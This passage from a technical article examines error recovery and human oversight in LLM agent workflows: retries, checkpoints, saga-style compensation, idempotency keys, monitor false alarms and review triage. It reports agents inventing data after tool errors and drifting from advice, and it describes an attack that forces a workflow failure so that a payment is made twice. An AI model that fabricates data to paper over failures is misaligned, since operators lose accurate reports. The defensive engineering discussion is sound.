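| Retry with the error described | The step changed nothing outside the workflow, and the model has the information to do better | The model rereads the email after a note that its order number does not appear there |
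| Insert the correct value | Software can look up the value in a trusted source | The software copies the amount from the order database |
| Return to a checkpoint | Later steps have already used the error | The workflow restarts from just before the order lookup |
| Undo completed actions | The run has changed an outside system | The shop reclaims a payment from the wrong customer |
| Switch to a simpler method | The same step keeps failing | The customer picks the order from a list on a web page |
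| Ask a person | The evidence is unclear and a mistake would be expensive | An employee works out which of two $60 orders the customer means |
| End the run | Further steps would achieve nothing | The payment service stays down, so the workflow stops and reports what it did and didn't do |

One alarm often requires several of these responses. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in agent workflows, divides each response into three parts: what to do about the failed step, where the workflow continues, and how to restore its state. If recovery fails, the framework passes the case to a person or another agent.

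### What makes a retry work?

A retry helps only if the second attempt can go differently. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested this on five live runs for each kind of planted fault. Retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal. When a tool was broken, the new call returned the same broken result, so the system escalated the case. The system also ended looping runs after 10 steps, down from 30. Yu and colleagues propose this kind of forced stop.

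The wording of the error message matters too. In a larger test in the same paper, the agent resumed 55 runs that had produced wrong answers, each from its last information-gathering step and with one of several messages.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| No message, only a fresh attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
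| The name of the failed check and the values involved | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the last message was clearly better than a fresh attempt. The message that included values gave the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs but did no better than a general reminder, so access to the answer doesn't seem to be what helps.

Agents can also ignore an error message altogether, and a badly handled retry can then turn an ordinary tool failure into a hallucination. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts, reports more than 70 cases in which an agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid usage. In severe cases, the agent responded to the error by inventing data, with phrases such as "Let's assume the file contains...".

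An agent that follows advice at first may stop later in the run. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a diagnosis of their failed run before the next attempt, then recorded when each agent first broke the advice. Across 173 reruns, 99% of agents followed the advice at the start, 71% were still following it at step 5, and about half at step 13. A short reminder just before the risky step is probably more useful than a long message at the beginning.

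### Corrections that go missing

A workflow can detect an error and still fail to correct it. In 87 of the 266 interventions (32.7%) by Singh and Pawar's boundary gates, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not use the correction, which left a gap in the report.

Overall, the gates caught 76.9% of the altered figures, and 54.0% ended up corrected. Without gates, 26.6% ended up corrected, presumably because some correct figures survived elsewhere in the text. The gates therefore about doubled the share corrected.

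A gap is usually better than a false number for a human reader, but in a workflow the next model may fill the gap with a guess. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value into the agent's context, but have not tested this. The 36% result above is a reason for some caution, since those agents often had the right total and didn't use it. If the software has the right value, it could replace the wrong one in the text before the next agent reads it, so that the fix doesn't rely on the agent following an instruction. The workflow would still need to redo any ratio or explanation it had already derived from the wrong figure.

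### Removing the false statement

After an alarm, it is safer to restore the model's context (the text it reads before each step) from before the false statement than to add a correction next to it, which leaves the false statement in the context. In a study by Gong and colleagues, receiving agents copied wrong answers even when the message was labeled unverified. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors also makes some models more likely to err again. The restored context needs only a short note about the failed check, which doesn't have to repeat the wrong value.

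Copies of the hallucination can also remain in other places, such as a summary, a message to another agent or the long-term memory that later runs read. The software has to remove these copies too, but keep the original in the log so that people can investigate it.

### Checkpoints and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the workflow state, including the facts gathered so far and the steps still to do. Restoring one works well for errors that have stayed inside the workflow. For actions in the outside world, developers can borrow an idea from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the *saga*, a long operation split into steps that each take effect separately. Every step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ that offsets its effects. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything before it, in reverse order:

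Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to LLM agents that book travel. If a train booking fails after the flight and hotel are booked, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

After a hallucination, this scheme also needs to compensate for the effects of the hallucinated step itself, because that step has often succeeded. A failed booking has usually left nothing to undo, so compensation can start with the step before it.

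Suppose the model hallucinates an order number in step 1, and the number matches another customer's order. The workflow pays that customer $60 and emails a confirmation before a monitor detects that the number was not in the original request.

| Step | What it changed | Response | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find order | Put the wrong order in the workflow state | Restore the checkpoint from before step 1 | Yes |
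| 2. Check policy | Recorded an approval for that order | Restore the same checkpoint | Yes |
| 3. Issue refund | Sent $60 to the other customer | Reclaim the $60 | No, only offset, and the attempt may fail |
| 4. Notify customer | Put a message in the other customer's inbox | Send a correction | No, since the customer may have read it |

Recovery then takes five steps:

1. The software pauses the run and holds any calls that have not gone out.
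2. It reads the payments database and the email log to find out which actions really happened.
3. It runs the compensating steps in reverse order, first the correction email and then the request to reclaim the money.
4. It restores the checkpoint from before step 1 and adds a note that the order number must appear in the customer's email.
5. It restarts the workflow, which should now refund the right customer.

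The developer should write the compensating steps in advance, because a model that improvises them could make a second mistake while fixing the first. If the other customer's bank refuses the $60 charge, the case has to go to a person. It also helps to put irreversible steps as late as possible in the workflow, so that a monitor has more time to catch an error before they run.

When the software restores a checkpoint, it must keep its record of outside actions intact. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security paper, describes an invoice workflow that saves a checkpoint after the user approves a payment. The payment goes through, but an attacker makes the next operation fail. The software returns to the checkpoint, where the payment still looks undone, and pays again. An ordinary crash at the same moment could also cause a second payment.

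Language models can make a similar mistake when they replan. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a driver had reached the airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert came at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport just after 1:00. Their system, SagaLLM, keeps completed actions in a log that the planning model can't change. They demonstrate it on a few planning problems and report no success rates, so their paper is better evidence that the problem exists than that SagaLLM solves it.

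### Why a repeated step needs a request key

A refund can go through even if the reply never arrives. If the workflow then resends the request, the payment service can't distinguish the repeat from a second refund for the same amount. To prevent a double payment, the software creates a unique *request key*, also called an idempotency key, for the refund, stores it and sends it with every attempt. When the service receives a key it has already processed, it returns the first result without paying again.

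*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, has each tool build the key from chosen input fields. If these were only the customer and the amount, a customer who returned two $60 orders would get only one refund. If they included a reason written by the model, a retry with different wording would produce a new key and a second refund. The order number and the customer's request number would be better choices.

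Keys can also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* stores them for 24 hours by default, so a refund that waits for review from Friday to Monday would lose its protection. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues include a time period in the key, so a retry in the next period would get a different key. Before retrying, they also check whether the action has already happened, which covers much of this gap.

Some systems leave the key optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. In the paper's formal model, repeating a purchase request without a key could repeat both the payment and the order.

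### How much do recovery systems recover?

The best measured systems recover many failed runs, though part of the gain comes just from trying again. After a run fails, AgentTether builds a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on, and uses the graph to find suspicious steps. A language model then writes a diagnosis for the next attempt, and AgentTether adds reminders during that attempt if the agent strays. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 261 customer-service tasks with Qwen3.7-max, which failed 123 of them at first. With up to three more attempts per task, AgentTether repaired 85 of the 123, plain retries repaired 53, and retries guided by the agent's own written reflection on what had gone wrong repaired 55.

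Most of the advantage came from banking tasks, where AgentTether repaired 49 of 83 failures and plain retries repaired 22. The live reminders sometimes did harm there. Three tasks succeeded only without them, although thirteen succeeded only with them. The three received an average of 29 reminders each, compared with 11 for the thirteen.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that intervenes before anything has gone wrong. Before every action that changes external state, it reminds the agent of the relevant rules and asks the user to confirm the action. Such actions make up only 14% to 18% of steps but account for most of the risk. On airline tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for an action that only reads data. The difference is partly due to the benchmark, which scores a run largely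 by the final state of the database.

| System and test | Success before | Success after | Cost | Harm to good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-Time Detection and Repair*, 120 runs | 52% | 73% | About one extra model call per run | None, since the checks flagged no good runs |
| AgentTether, 261 tasks | 53% | 85% (73% with plain retries) | 1.2 million tokens per failed task, 13% fewer than plain retries | Not tested |
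| SABER, largest gain (Qwen3-Thinking, airline) | 58.5% | 78.2% | A confirmation about every sixth turn | Not reported separately |
| SABER, largest loss (Claude Sonnet 4, retail) | 82.3% | 81.0% | A confirmation about every sixth turn | Not reported separately |

The AgentTether percentages are calculated from the number of tasks it repaired. The SABER rows come from a corrected version of τ-bench, and SABER's small loss could easily be due to chance.

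AgentTether's 85% probably overstates how well it would do in real use. The benchmark's scoring identified the failed runs, but a real operator would need a monitor to find them, and the monitor would miss some failures and flag some good runs. Each new attempt also presumably began with a fresh database, whereas in a real shop the wrong payment from the first attempt would still be there.

SABER's results depend on simulated users, who answer every question and know what they want. However, the reminders alone raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.0%, about half of the full gain. Reminders require no user input, so they are an easy measure to try first.

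### Harm to runs that were fine

A repair can spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict, partway through a run, whether the run would fail (AUROC 0.94). When the predicted risk was high enough, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that failure was likely. With MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent, even the best version of this intervention reduced success on a set of research questions from 64% to 38.5%. With GLM-4.7, the best version made no difference.

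Their explanation depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, a small agent failed 89% of the time, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and intervention should have helped slightly. In the full test, the best result that was statistically clear was a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

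Most businesses would not deploy an agent that fails 89% of the time. If the refund workflow failed in 5% of runs, intervention with the same r would help only if it spoiled fewer than 0.6% of good runs. The critic's accuracy matters here because a critic that rarely flags good runs can rarely spoil them, but false alarms add up when it checks every step.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot on 50 tasks before deployment. This is sensible, but 50 tasks can give only a rough estimate. Their value of d is probably based on about 16 successful runs, and some of those might have failed on a second attempt anyway. The interventions were also crude because they gave the agent no reason for the alarm.

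### When is a pause worth its cost?

The earlier rule for stopping a run has to count the value of a good run lost. A run paused for review can continue afterwards, so the pause costs about the same whether the run is good or bad, and the rule becomes simpler. If q is again the chance of failure, L the loss that a pause would avoid and c now the cost of pausing, the workflow should pause if

q × L > c

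With a 10% chance of failure, a $500 loss and a $20 review, the expected saving is $50, so the workflow should pause.

L includes only losses the pause can still prevent. Before the payment, L may be the full $500. Afterwards, L is only the extra amount the shop can recover by acting sooner.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer will spot the error. If reviewers catch only 30% of the bad runs they see, the expected saving falls to $15, and the same pause is no longer worthwhile. The best estimate of q is the share of similar past alarms that were correct. A model's stated confidence can be a poor substitute, as the tests on customer-service tasks showed.

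### Too many alarms

Even if every alarm is worth pausing for, a company may not have enough people to check them all. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, 2% of them bad, the combined LumiMAS detector would raise 1,266 alarms, of which 129 would be right. At ten minutes per alarm, roughly what Trajel's reviewers needed, a company with that many runs a day would need 211 hours of checking a day, or 26 full-time employees.

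Three reviewers could check 144 of the company's alarms. If they picked them at random, they would find about 15 bad runs. Filtering all the alarms first with LumiMAS's classifier agent would leave about 312, of which 116 would be correct. By checking 144 of those, the same reviewers would find about 54 bad runs. The filter's false alarm rate is uncertain, but the advantage of filtering is large.

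When reviewers can't check every run, they should consider the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. A run with a 40% chance of losing $60 has an expected loss of $24, while a run with a 10% chance of losing $500 has an expected loss of $50. If the reviews take equally long, reviewers should check the second run first.

Where developers can write exact checks, reviewers have far fewer false alarms to handle. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a statistical monitor flagged 17% of good runs, while checks that recalculated totals and looked for missing calls flagged none of 63, and none of 64 in a later test. The exact checks' false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. Developers could reasonably let exact checks stop a run and use the statistical scores only to decide which runs people read first.

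If nine out of ten alarms are false, reviewers may also start approving runs without reading them closely. The company can measure this by adding known bad runs to the queue and counting how many they catch.

An alarm is quicker to review if it shows the proposed action, the failed check and the evidence for both. In SABER, a language model writes the request for confirmation, so the request could contain a hallucination. Displaying the exact order number, amount and recipient from the tool call avoids this risk.

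The approval step can fail as well. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that systems with human approval may break down if developers implement the control logic incorrectly. For example, if a workflow treated a request as approved after an hour without an answer, every refund that an overloaded team didn't reach in time would go out unchecked. For payments, the safer default is to keep holding the money and tell the customer about the delay.
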